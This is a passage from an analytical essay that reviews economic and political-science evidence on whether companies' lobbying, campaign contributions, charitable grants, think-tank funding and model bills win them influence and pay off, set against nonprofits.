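The $145.60 figure comes from their earlier estimate of what a vote is worth to a politician. They use it because a large employer may not need to spend much. Walmart, for instance, gives little to members of Congress from Arkansas, where it has its headquarters and many employees, yet these politicians listen to it.

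For 2015–16 the footprint averaged about 0.05 percent of revenue. These companies typically spend 5 to 10 percent of revenue on research and a similar share on marketing. The median footprint was about $2.6 million and the mean about $7 million, while the median pay of an S&P 500 chief executive was $9.9 million. The footprint's dollar figures are somewhat uncertain because the chapter describes them as averages of the two years and the appendix describes them as sums. If the appendix is right, the yearly amounts are half as large.

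Employees' votes were the largest component, followed by lobbying, charity, connections and campaign contributions. The footprint is therefore a better measure of the influence a company has than of the influence it seeks. The votes of 50,000 American employees add about $7.3 million to a company's footprint, even if its managers have never thought about politics. They would add the same amount to a charitable hospital's footprint, and the two organizations would appear to converge because of how the measure works. The other four components are more useful for testing the pursuit premise.

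The footprint also omits public advocacy and "dark money", political spending through groups that don't have to name their donors. Bombardini and Trebbi had no systematic data on either. Companies do both, so a comparison with nonprofits would understate the companies' efforts and make the premise look stronger.

### Threats that leave no record

Suppose a company threatens to finance a challenger to a senator in the next primary if she votes for a certain bill. If she believes the threat and votes against the bill, the company gets what it wanted without spending anything. If she doesn't believe it and votes for the bill, the company may fund the challenger, and the money shows up in the records only then. Recorded spending may therefore be highest where threats fail. Economists call such payments "off-equilibrium" because they happen only if somebody departs from the expected course. Bombardini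 and Trebbi acknowledge that their method can't observe them.

Nonprofits can make such threats too. AARP, the association for older Americans, gives nothing to candidates, but a politician who angers it has to worry about its members' votes. Because the records miss these threats, they understate how much both companies and nonprofits seek influence, and it isn't clear which group's efforts they understate more.

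An organization with no recorded spending may have made an effective threat or may have no interest in politics, and the records don't show which. The possibility of hidden threats makes low spending weaker evidence against the pursuit premise, but it isn't evidence for the premise.

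## What lobbying returns, and why most firms do not lobby

The payoff premise holds for lobbying only if organizations get more out of it than they put in. For an investor-owned firm, whose final goal is profit, both sides of that comparison are sums of money. Suppose a proposed law is worth $V$ to a firm. The firm pays $c$ to get started as a lobbyist and then spends $s$ on this law, and its efforts raise the law's chance of passing by $\Delta p$. On average, lobbying pays if

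$$\Delta p\times V>s+c$$

Researchers can often estimate $V$ and $s$, but $\Delta p$ is harder because nobody can observe what Congress would have done if one firm had not lobbied. Estimates of the returns to lobbying differ largely because studies handle $\Delta p$ differently, and the most famous study leaves it out.

### The 2004 tax holiday

The most quoted estimate is that a dollar of lobbying returns $220. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) based it on a tax break in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. American companies owed US tax on most foreign profits only when they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. The Act gave them one chance to bring it home and pay tax on only 15 percent of it, which cut the top rate from 35 percent to 5.25 percent. Companies disclosed in their audited accounts how much they brought home,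 which made it possible to estimate their tax savings. This is rarely possible with a tax law, because tax returns are confidential.

*$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), a blog post that reprints the study's introduction, reports that the study covers 476 companies, which together brought home $298 billion. The 93 that had lobbied for the lower rate brought home $208 billion, spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax. The Christian Science Monitor (2009) reported that the drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion.

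The return of about $220 per dollar is the total savings divided by the total lobbying spending, so it doesn't measure how much the lobbying raised the law's chance of passing. The other 383 companies repatriated about $90 billion on the same terms, and the study doesn't count them as having lobbied. Any one of the 93 that did lobby would also have got the low rate without lobbying, provided the rest had still succeeded. The average company among the 93 spent about $3 million and saved about $670 million. If its spending raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, it gained $6.7 million in expected savings, or about $2.20 per dollar. It gained nothing if the other 92 would have succeeded anyway.

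The estimated savings look too high. They come to about 30 percent of the money the 93 companies brought home, roughly the whole gap between the two tax rates. That would be right only if the companies would otherwise have brought home the same amount and paid the full 35 percent. Many would probably have left the money abroad, and those that brought it home could have subtracted the tax they had already paid to foreign governments from what they owed.

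The study also picked a campaign that had succeeded and had been lucky in its timing. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, explain that the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and that the European Union began imposing tariffs in March 2004 to force its repeal. Repeal would save the US Treasury about $50 billion, and companies began suggesting uses for the money. Before then, a tax break of this kind had stood little chance. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition to get a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 and gave up in March 2012 without getting one, a return of minus 100 percent.

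Chen and colleagues tried to get a better estimate from the same law, using 511 politically active companies with foreign operations. To isolate the effect of lobbying, they used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom each company had given most in 2001–02. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needs to spend less to win support for a tax cut, but that the ally's ideology would not directly affect how much money the company brought home. For the median company, a $1 million increase in lobbying over the previous two years' spending was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. When they used total lobbying instead of the increase, the figure was about $7 million.

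The lower figure seems safer because, by the usual statistical test, the ally's ideology predicted total lobbying well but predicted the increase too weakly. Chen and colleagues describe their estimates as upper bounds. Both figures relate a company's lobbying to the amount it brought home, but a company that had never lobbied could bring money home at the same tax rate. Neither figure therefore measures how much a company's lobbying improved the odds of getting the law.

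### How far lobbying changes the odds

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much lobbying changes a policy's odds of becoming law. She collected 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, and tracked each one across bills because policies often move between them. For example, a proposal to extend a tax credit for solar energy died with an energy bill and then became law as part of the bank bailout. Of the 538 policies, 45 became law. Kang grouped 42 of the largest energy lobbyists into coalitions for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewables, and modelled each policy as a contest in which every coalition decides whether to lobby and how much to spend.

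Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by only about 0.05 percentage points on average. If a lone coalition spent $3 million against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass, the policy's chance would fall by about 1.2 points. The same sum spent in support of a hopeless policy would add only 0.05 points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so tiny changes were enough to repay the cost. The coal coalition, for example, spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $802 million to it. A change of 0.1 percentage points in its favor would therefore be worth about $802,000, nearly three times what it spent. Kang puts the average net return at between 137 and 152 percent, a profit of roughly $1.40 to $1.50 on each dollar spent.

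These returns depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The lobbying reports don't show what a coalition spent on each policy, so Kang assumed that coalitions lobby only when they expect to gain, and that they keep spending until the last dollar brings in a dollar of expected benefit. In her model each dollar achieves less than the one before, so if the last dollar breaks even, the earlier ones must have made a profit. The model therefore could not have shown lobbying to be a bad investment, whatever the records contained. Her estimate of how fast the effect of each dollar shrinks implies an average benefit of about $3.50 per dollar, before entry costs and the reactions of rivals.

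Kang has an outside check on her estimates of what the policies were worth. For 27 of the policies, mostly subsidies for renewable energy, the bills listed how much the government would spend. These sums averaged $736 million, close to the $770 million that her model gives for a policy directly affecting the renewables coalition. This makes her values plausible, but she still assumes that the coalitions calculated correctly. Her results are also for coalitions, not individual firms. A single coal company would share in the benefit even if the rest of its coalition paid for all the lobbying, so the return on its own lobbying could be much lower.

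The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a much larger effect in the fight over the Waxman-Markey bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. The bill would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. People could bet on its passage in a prediction market, and emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that Meng and Rode compared the betting prices with share prices. If a company's shares fell whenever passage became more likely, the company stood to lose from the bill. Meng had used a similar method in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* to estimate that the bill would reduce the value of listed firms by $150 billion.

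Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Companies that stood to gain from the bill spent more than those that stood to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Rode's summary of the working paper gives an average return of more than 400 percent. The 13-point effect is far larger than Kang's 0.05, but it is the combined effect of all corporate lobbying on one very prominent bill, while Kang averaged over hundreds of policies, most of them obscure.

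The 400 percent figure, like Kang's, comes from a model of a lobbying contest. Meng and Rode also found that companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, a result that depends less on the model. We would expect this if companies lobby because they think it will help them. The finding doesn't show that they were right, and the bill that some of them lobbied for never became law.

### Evidence from share prices

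If lobbying is a good investment, share prices should reflect it. *Betting on the Wrong Horse* (Blanga-Gubbay and Hennicke, 2019) examines companies that had lobbied on the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that the United States and 11 other countries signed in February 2016. Almost all of these companies supported the agreement. Donald Trump opposed it, but on the eve of the election that November, The New York Times gave Hillary Clinton an 85 percent chance of winning. Trump's victory was therefore a surprise, and it made American ratification very unlikely. Shares in the companies that had lobbied for the agreement fell for four days while the market rose. They lagged behind the market for more than five weeks, and the companies that had spent the most on lobbying lost the most.

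The companies lost value in all three versions of the study, but the size of the loss varies. One version of *Betting on the Wrong Horse* puts it at 3.15 percent. In another, Hennicke and Blanga-Gubbay report returns 0.41 percentage points lower over ten days. The third version, *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* (2025), gives 1.68 percent.

The losses suggest that the agreement was valuable to the companies, but they are weak evidence of whether lobbying helped bring it about. A large exporter would gain from a trade agreement whether or not it had lobbied for one, and its shares would fall when the agreement collapsed. Blanga-Gubbay and Hennicke's second finding bears more directly on influence. After the American withdrawal, the other 11 countries went ahead but suspended 22 items from the original text, presumably because it was the United States that had wanted them. American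 companies' lobbying was related to these items, so some companies may have got the terms they asked for and then lost them because of an election.

Other researchers have compared the market values of companies that do and don't lobby, and some have found that lobbying is associated with lower value. *Is Lobbying Valuable?* (Lee and Lincoln, 2020) describes one such study, by Hadani and Schuler (2013), which followed 1,114 large American companies from 1998 to 2008. Hadani and Schuler found that lobbying, political donations and the appointment of former officials as directors were all associated with lower market value.

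Lee and Lincoln studied listed American companies from 1998 to 2015 using Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q means investors expect the company to create more value from its assets than they cost. The average Q was 1.85 for companies that lobbied and 2.85 for those that didn't.

That comparison alone proves little, because companies choose whether to lobby. Lobbying companies are larger and older on average, and many are in heavily regulated industries such as electricity, where nobody expects rapid growth. A company may also start lobbying because a new rule threatens it, in which case the threat, rather than the lobbying, would lower its value. Lee and Lincoln controlled for lasting differences between companies and for many characteristics that change over time, then used a method that allows for unobserved reasons to lobby.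 Lobbying still appeared to reduce Tobin's Q.

Their review of earlier work shows that most studies of political activity found a positive relationship with company value. Some evidence for a positive effect does not depend on comparing different companies. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* reports that when the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act tightened the lobbying rules in 2007, shares in the companies that lobbied most fell by 0.7 percent over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days. If lobbying reduced these companies' value, a law that made it harder should have raised their share prices.

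The negative results still can't be dismissed, because they come from studies that allowed for lobbying to be a mistake, whereas Kang's method could only produce positive returns. Companies might also lobby for reasons unrelated to profit, such as managers' own enjoyment, which Chen and colleagues mention. Lobbying probably does pay for large companies with a lot at stake, but at a rate far below $220 per dollar spent. The evidence that it pays for the average company that lobbies is mixed. All of these studies measure payoffs to investor-owned firms, so they don't test whether lobbying benefits organizations with other final goals, such as universities, whose returns take a different form.

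### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Candidates were spending about $200 million, while government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) updated the comparison. The last column of this table divides the government benefit by the campaign contributions.

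| Industry | Campaign contributions | Government benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in contracts (2000) | About $10,000 |
| Crop growers and processors | $3.3 million (2000) | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports (2000) | About $6,700 |
| Dairy farmers | $1.3 million (2000) | Almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 law) | About $770 |
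| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in subsidies to the whole energy industry (1999) | About $50 |
| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | More than $5 billion over five years | About $26,000 |

If these were real rates of return, companies should have been giving much more. Legal limits weren't stopping them. A company's political action committee, a fund financed by its managers and staff, could give each candidate up to $10,000 in a two-year election cycle. The average gift was $1,700, and only 4 percent of gifts were near the limit. About 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had no such fund.

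Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most campaign money is a form of political participation rather than an investment. They estimate that individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in average amounts of about $115. People who give such small sums don't expect a subsidy in return. They give because they want to take part in politics, and they give more as their incomes rise, just as they spend more on other things they enjoy. Only about one in four of the studies reviewed supported the popular idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. When Ansolabehere and colleagues allowed for differences between legislators and their constituents, they found little remaining connection between money and votes. On this view, it is puzzling that companies and other organized interests give anything.

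This answer fits campaign contributions better than lobbying. Companies pay for lobbying out of their own funds, and *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) reports that total spending on it is about nine times as large as campaign contributions. If executives lobbied mainly because they enjoyed meeting senators, lobbying would serve their goals at the owners' expense. That would fit Lee and Lincoln's results, but it would fit less well with Meng and Rode's finding that spending rises with the stakes.

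A simpler answer is that the table has the same flaw as the $220 estimate. Both divide the value of a policy by the money spent, regardless of how much difference the spending made. The government would have bought weapons even if defence contractors had given nothing. If a few million dollars changes the odds of a policy by a fraction of a percentage point, as in Kang's study, modest spending is sensible even when the policy is very valuable.

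The same reasoning explains why companies that already lobby don't spend more. In Kang's model, the last dollar a coalition spends only just pays for itself, so the coalition has no reason to spend more even if its average return is 140 percent. That average might give companies that don't lobby a reason to start, but Kang suggests that something keeps them out, perhaps a lack of access to politicians.

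### The cost of getting started

Most companies don't lobby, at least under their own names. Kerr and colleagues followed 3,260 American companies listed on the stock market throughout 1998–2006, and only 10 percent lobbied at any point in those nine years. Those that did had, on average, about four times the sales of the others. A company that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying in the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

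Kerr and colleagues explain this pattern mainly by the cost of starting to lobby. A company has to find suitable lobbyists, teach them about its business, decide what to ask for, learn who its allies are and gradually win politicians' trust. Large companies can afford this more easily. A company that already lobbies has a reason to continue, because it would have to repeat some of this work if it stopped and started again. It also tends to get better at lobbying with practice.

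A cut in H-1B visas, which let American companies hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs, provided a test. The annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, when a law that had temporarily raised it expired, as Kerr and colleagues recount in an article for LSE. The date had been known for years. Companies that already lobbied on other issues began lobbying on immigration. Most companies that had never lobbied still didn't, even if they relied heavily on the visas. The visas were presumably worth just as much to some of these companies, but they would also have had to pay the cost of starting to lobby.

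Companies may also keep lobbying out of habit, or because their public affairs departments want to protect their budgets. The shift to immigration shows that the companies weren't just repeating the previous year's work, but a department looking for something to do would have made the same shift. Entry costs probably explain much of the pattern, but not all of it.

Some companies don't lobby because they can benefit from the lobbying of others. For example, 383 companies used the 2004 tax holiday without lobbying for it. Others pay a trade association to lobby for them. The US Chamber of Commerce, one of the largest lobbying groups, says that 96 percent of its members have 100 employees or fewer. The 10 percent figure therefore understates how many companies support lobbying in some form.

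In *Mitigating Policy Uncertainty*, Buzard, Canen and Saiegh (2025) reach a similar conclusion about costs from a more recent sample. They studied 2,492 listed companies before the 2020 presidential election, about 32 percent of which had lobbied in the preceding year. That proportion is higher than Kerr and colleagues found, partly because the sample includes only companies whose stock options are traded, and these companies tend to be larger. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date, and it costs more when investors expect the share price to swing widely. Buzard and colleagues compared options that expired at different times after the election to estimate how much investors expected the result to move each company's share price.

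Investors expected smaller swings in the share prices of companies that lobbied. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, the gap was between 11.5 and 21.8 percent of the average swing. For example, the toy maker Hasbro had spent $400,000 on lobbying and its rival Mattel had spent nothing, and in the days around the election investors expected more trouble for Mattel. The same difference appeared across the sample and in data from the 2016 election. Lobbying may therefore work partly as insurance against bad surprises. A company could reasonably pay for that even if its profits were no higher in an average year.

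Buzard and colleagues modelled how companies decide whether to lobby, and estimated that the benefits exceed the costs for only about a third of them. Returns are very high for a few companies and fall quickly as spending rises. The model assumes that companies lobby when it pays, and about a third of them did lobby, so the estimate largely restates their behaviour. That behaviour is consistent with good judgement, but some of the companies that did not lobby could be missing a profitable opportunity.

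### Rare lobbying and the pursuit premise

Most investor-owned firms don't lobby, so the pursuit premise would be false even for them if it meant that nearly every organization lobbies. A more reasonable version is that organizations with different final goals seek influence when they expect it to be worth the cost. The evidence fits this version fairly well, since lobbying is more common among large companies and companies tend to spend more when more is at stake. Based on Tarsney's analysis, we would also expect this behavior from agents with rivals.

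Some companies depended on the visas, had years of warning and still did not lobby. A defender of this version can still say that any organization that stayed out found the cost too high, but these companies' inaction makes that somewhat less convincing. Either starting to lobby would have cost them more than the visas were worth to them, or they behaved like Grace's pseudo-agents and overlooked something that would have helped. Kerr and colleagues prefer the first explanation, but they inferred the entry costs from the companies' behaviour rather than measuring them directly.

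When lobbying is rare among organizations of all kinds, a charity or cooperative that doesn't lobby is only weak evidence against the thesis that influence helps organizations with a wide range of goals. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of charities would lobby if the thesis were true and 5 percent would if it were false. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident in the thesis should drop only to 49 percent after finding a charity that doesn't lobby, but should rise to 67 percent after finding one that does.

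Comparisons between organizations that do the same work for different owners therefore need to match them by size too. A small charity without a lobbyist is like most listed companies, and comparing it with Microsoft, which spent $58 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2006, would be misleading. Lobbying also varies widely by line of work. In Buzard and colleagues' sample, 64 percent of utilities lobbied but only 26 percent of shops, wholesalers and restaurants did, although all were investor-owned.

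## Campaign money, charity, think tanks and model bills

A company that employs no lobbyists may still give money to campaigns, charities or research groups. These payments affect policy less directly than lobbying does. A campaign contribution benefits a company only if it wins access to a politician, the access changes what the politician does, and that change produces a policy that helps the company. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* quotes this sequence from an academic study to argue that contributions rarely buy favours. The council is a trade association for public affairs professionals, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The sequence is still useful because different studies test different steps in it.

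### PACs and super PACs

Since 1907, federal law has barred companies from giving their own money to candidates. A company can instead have a political action committee, or PAC, which collects up to $5,000 a year from each employee or shareholder and gives to candidates. Since 2010, PACs of all kinds have often given about half a billion dollars per two-year election cycle, according to Bombardini and Trebbi, and most of the money comes from corporate PACs.

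A super PAC can take unlimited sums, including money straight from a company's accounts, but it can't give any of it to a candidate. It has to campaign independently, for example by buying advertisements. Super PACs appeared after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, and they raised more than $5 billion for the 2024 elections. AI companies and their investors have since begun using them too.

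In 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided that scripts and leaflets for door-to-door canvassing don't count as public communications, so a super PAC may coordinate them with a candidate. Elon Musk's America PAC canvassed for Donald Trump that year. Musk's political spending came to about $288 million. Bombardini and Trebbi compare this with the revenue of Tesla and SpaceX, of which it was about 0.25 percent. It is hard to say whether the two companies were seeking influence or Musk was acting on his own politics, and only the first would count as evidence for the pursuit premise.

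Super PACs on the left and right partly cancel each other out, so their effect on who wins seems small. They may matter more because they make candidates anxious to have rich supporters of their own.

### Does a contribution get a meeting?

The best test of the first link is an experiment from the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All belonged to the same party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, the group had found about a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend.

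In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar legislators and picked one office from each group at random. The email to that office described the visitors as campaign donors, while the emails to the other two described them as constituents. The donor email didn't say which campaigns the visitors had given to.

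About half the offices offered a meeting whichever email they received, but those that knew about the donations offered more senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to attend in 8 of the 64 offices that knew (12.5 percent) and 3 of the 127 that didn't (2.4 percent). With other senior staff included, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Because there were so few top-level meetings, the true size of the gap is uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

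The experiment provides little evidence about the later links. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. Some offices may also have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared strongly about the bill. But changing a few words in an email is a weak treatment compared with giving a legislator money, so large donors may well get more access than these visitors did.

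### Does it pay the company?

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch tested whether corporate donations lead to political favours that raise a company's value, in a study called *Quid Pro Quo?* that they summarize in a brief for the Cato Institute. If politicians repay corporate donors with favours, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it supported wins. But successful companies are better at backing winners, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore looked at very close elections, where luck largely decides which companies' candidates win.

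Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes a study of 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. A narrow win for a candidate raised the share price of a company that had donated to them by 0.05 percent on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could rule out an average effect above 0.3 percent. Because close races leave out powerful legislators with safe seats, the researchers also checked whether donors' share prices moved with their candidates' betting odds in 119 Senate races. They found no significant relationship.

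This result is only weak evidence against the payoff premise, because the study could not detect a gain as small as the typical contribution. The median company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A rise of 0.0004 percent in its value would repay that, and the smallest effect the study could rule out is about 800 times as large. If the 0.05 percent estimate were right, the company would gain about $500,000. Spenkuch accepts that contributions may be a good investment, though a very small one. The study does rule out the idea that the average contribution buys a favour worth a substantial part of the company.

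Some studies do find large effects. Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, compared companies that had backed the winners of close special elections with companies that had backed the losers. The winners' backers did better by 1.7 to 6.8 percent of their market value. Bombardini and Trebbi also describe research showing that companies get worse terms when they renegotiate government contracts after a politician they had supported unexpectedly leaves office. But *Quid Pro Quo?* covers far more elections than Akey's study, so it is probably the better guide to the average contribution. Its results also match those of *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions*, which found that share prices hardly moved when regulators and courts changed the rules on hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving.

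Even if contributions benefit a company, the money in its PAC has to come from individuals. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch point out that no one in a company, including the chief executive, gains enough from having another friendly politician in office to justify giving on financial grounds alone. People who give anyway may enjoy politics, as Ansolabehere and colleagues argued, or may want to please their employer.

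### Executives' own money

Executives and directors also give to candidates directly. Teso (2022), in *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, checked 401,557 of them, from 14,807 American companies, against donation records for 1999–2018. About 40 percent had given at least once, and they supplied 19 percent of all the money in federal donation records. If much of this giving served their companies, corporate PACs would account for only part of what companies spend on candidates.

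To separate business motives from ideology, Teso followed the same executive and the same politician over time. An executive was 11 percent more likely to give to a member of Congress once the member joined a committee that mattered to the executive's industry. The increase was 20 percent for members of the majority party, who have the most power over legislation, and zero for members of the minority party. This difference suggests that executives were responding to that power, and not just to the interest in their industry that a politician reveals by joining the committee. The increase was larger still for committee chairs, and it appeared as soon as the politician joined.

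This is good evidence for the cause premise as it applies to companies, because the giving closely follows a politician's usefulness. Executives are also more likely to give when their companies are lobbying. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* puts the difference at 31 percent, while Teso's most cautious estimate is about 10 percent. Teso thinks the donations help the lobbyists get access to politicians.

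The amounts are modest, though. Teso attributes about $20 million of these executives' donations over the whole period to politicians' seats on committees relevant to their companies. That is 5.8 percent of what the executives gave to politicians on such committees, and more than half of what the same companies' PACs gave. It is a lower bound, because a politician can help a company without sitting on a relevant committee. *Avenues of Influence*, which looks at chief executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies, concludes that they give mainly to advance their personal ideology. The two findings are compatible, since most of the money seems to reflect the donor's politics and a small part reflects the company's interests.

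### Gifts to charity

A politician can take some credit when a local charity gets a large grant, and may value the grant even more if the charity is a personal favourite. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to the Joe Baca Foundation in San Bernardino, California. Baca was the district's congressman and sat on the Financial Services Committee while Walmart was fighting the card companies over their fees.

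One such gift proves nothing, so Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, looked for a pattern in the grants of 324 corporate foundations. For each company and legislator, they counted the issues the company lobbied on that the legislator's committees also handled. When that number rose, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the legislator's district. They compared each foundation's giving to the same district over time, so a company's habit of giving near its headquarters can't explain the result. Giving to a district also fell when its legislator left Congress, and recovered later. PAC contributions followed much the same pattern.

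They also used legislators' financial disclosures to identify charities with a member of Congress on the board. After controlling for size, field and state, these charities were more than four times as likely as others to receive a corporate grant.

To estimate how much corporate charity is political, Bertrand and colleagues compared how strongly PAC contributions and charitable grants respond to overlapping issues. A 10 percent increase in overlapping issues raised PAC contributions by about 6.4 percent and charitable grants by about 0.4 percent, or about one-sixteenth as much. If all PAC money is political, and the political part of charity responds as strongly as PAC money does, then 6.3 percent of corporate charity is political. If a committee seat instead increases the usefulness of PAC money by twice as much as that of charity, the share doubles to 12.6 percent.

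American companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, and 6.3 percent of that is about $1.13 billion. This is two and a half times what PACs gave to candidates in the 2013–14 cycle and about a third of annual federal lobbying spending. The figure is rough because foundations paid out less than a third of corporate giving that year. Companies gave the rest directly and didn't have to disclose the recipients, so a company with something to hide would probably give this way.

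### Grantees who write to regulators

Grants may also influence what charities say. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to publish the draft, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. A regulator might discount a soft-drink company's comment about sugar but take the same point more seriously from a dentists' association.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched corporate foundations' grants to comments that companies and nonprofits filed on agency rules between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a grant, the recipient was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the donor had also commented on. Their two comments were worded more alike than other pairs of comments on the same rule, and more alike than the same pair's comments at other times. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion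 of its final rule was closer to the donor's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the donor by name.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or companies may be funding nonprofits that already agree with them but couldn't otherwise afford to comment. The closer match just after a grant fits the first explanation somewhat better, since under the second a company would have to time its grants to the moments when a nonprofit's views happened to match its own. But even if no nonprofit changed its mind, a regulator who didn't know about the grant would mistake a subsidized comment for an independent one. Some companies seem to understand this. In a leaked email about outside advocates for its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

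About 8 percent of the average company's foundation grants went to nonprofits that commented on the same rules. Bombardini and Trebbi add all of this to the 6.3 percent and count the total, 14.3 percent, in a company's political footprint. That is probably too much, since many of the grants must have been unrelated to the comments.

### Think tanks

Think tanks research public policy and recommend changes to it. Companies may fund them because officials and journalists treat think tanks' reports as expert opinion. In the United States, some of this funding appears in corporate foundations' tax returns, which list every grant above $5,000 and its recipient. Gifts made directly by a company don't appear there, and dark money is even harder to trace.

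A list of donors shows who gave money, but not what they got for it. Researchers found that 95 national public health organizations in the United States took money from Coca-Cola or PepsiCo between 2011 and 2015, but they didn't examine whether the money affected the organizations' positions. Case studies can provide a little more evidence. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". The timing suggests influence, though a single change of wording could have had another cause.

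The main difficulty is that donors choose whom to fund. A company that opposes carbon taxes will support economists who already oppose them, and their reports will agree with the company whether or not the money influenced them. To show that funding changed a think tank's conclusions, we would need to know what it would have published without the grant. *Hall of Mirrors* comes closest to this by following the same donor and recipient over time, but it studies comments on regulations rather than research, and only some of the nonprofits it covers are think tanks. Funding could also lead a think tank to avoid some questions entirely, which would leave no publications to compare.

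The pursuit premise depends less on whether the conclusions changed. A company that pays a friendly think tank to publish more is seeking influence even if every author is sincere.

### Model bills

Some organizations write the laws they want and look for legislators to introduce them. The best known is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members are state legislators, mostly Republicans, together with companies, trade associations and conservative groups. Legislators pay a small membership fee, while companies pay thousands of dollars. Members discuss draft laws in task forces on subjects such as energy or criminal justice. Once ALEC has adopted a draft as a model bill, any legislator can introduce it in their own state without saying where it came from. This saves a lot of work for state legislators, many of whom have little or no policy staff.

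Researchers detect these bills with software similar to plagiarism checkers. It splits each model bill and each state bill into short runs of words and looks for runs that appear in both. It has to discount phrases that nearly all bills contain, such as standard wording on when a law takes effect. The method misses bills that a legislator has rewritten, so it tends to undercount.

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) used text matching to identify state bills that drew on the many ALEC model bills that had leaked. The paper found that legislators relied on ALEC more when they were short of staff and time, and when they were conservative or close to business. ALEC therefore seems to gain influence partly by doing work that states don't pay staff to do.

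In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much larger investigation, which compared nearly a million bills with known model bills from many organizations. Over eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from a model, and more than 2,100 became law. Industry and conservative groups wrote most of the models, but liberal groups wrote some.

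A copied bill is clear evidence that an organization tried to shape the law, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, because the legislator might have written something similar without help. A model bill can also be copied from an existing law. In 2005, Florida passed its "stand your ground" law, which widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence. The National Rifle Association had campaigned for the law and then took it to ALEC, which made it a model bill later that year.

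### Unions and advocacy groups

Companies didn't invent most of these methods. A federation of unions, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, set up the first PAC in 1943, and corporate PACs became common only in the 1970s. A conservative nonprofit brought the *Citizens United* case, which freed unions as well as companies to spend on elections. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, an advocacy group used its members' donations to get meetings.

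Of the 1,397 large companies in *Hall of Mirrors*, 892 (64 percent) commented on at least one federal rule, compared with only about 5 percent of the nearly 213,000 nonprofits that had received corporate grants. Among those that commented, the median company did so on five rules and the median nonprofit on one. But size could account for much of the gap, since these were some of the largest companies in America and many of the grantees were presumably small local charities. The most active nonprofit, the Center for Biological Diversity, commented on 816 rules, not very far behind the most active company, Boeing, with 1,174.

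Some of the nonprofits' activity isn't independent of the companies'. Nearly 13 percent of their comments concerned rules on which a recent corporate donor had also commented. If a charity comments because a company paid it to, the comment is evidence of what the company wants, and counting the charity as a second organization seeking influence would exaggerate convergence. Even if we excluded all of these comments, most of the nonprofits' activity would remain, although direct corporate gifts could have prompted some of it.

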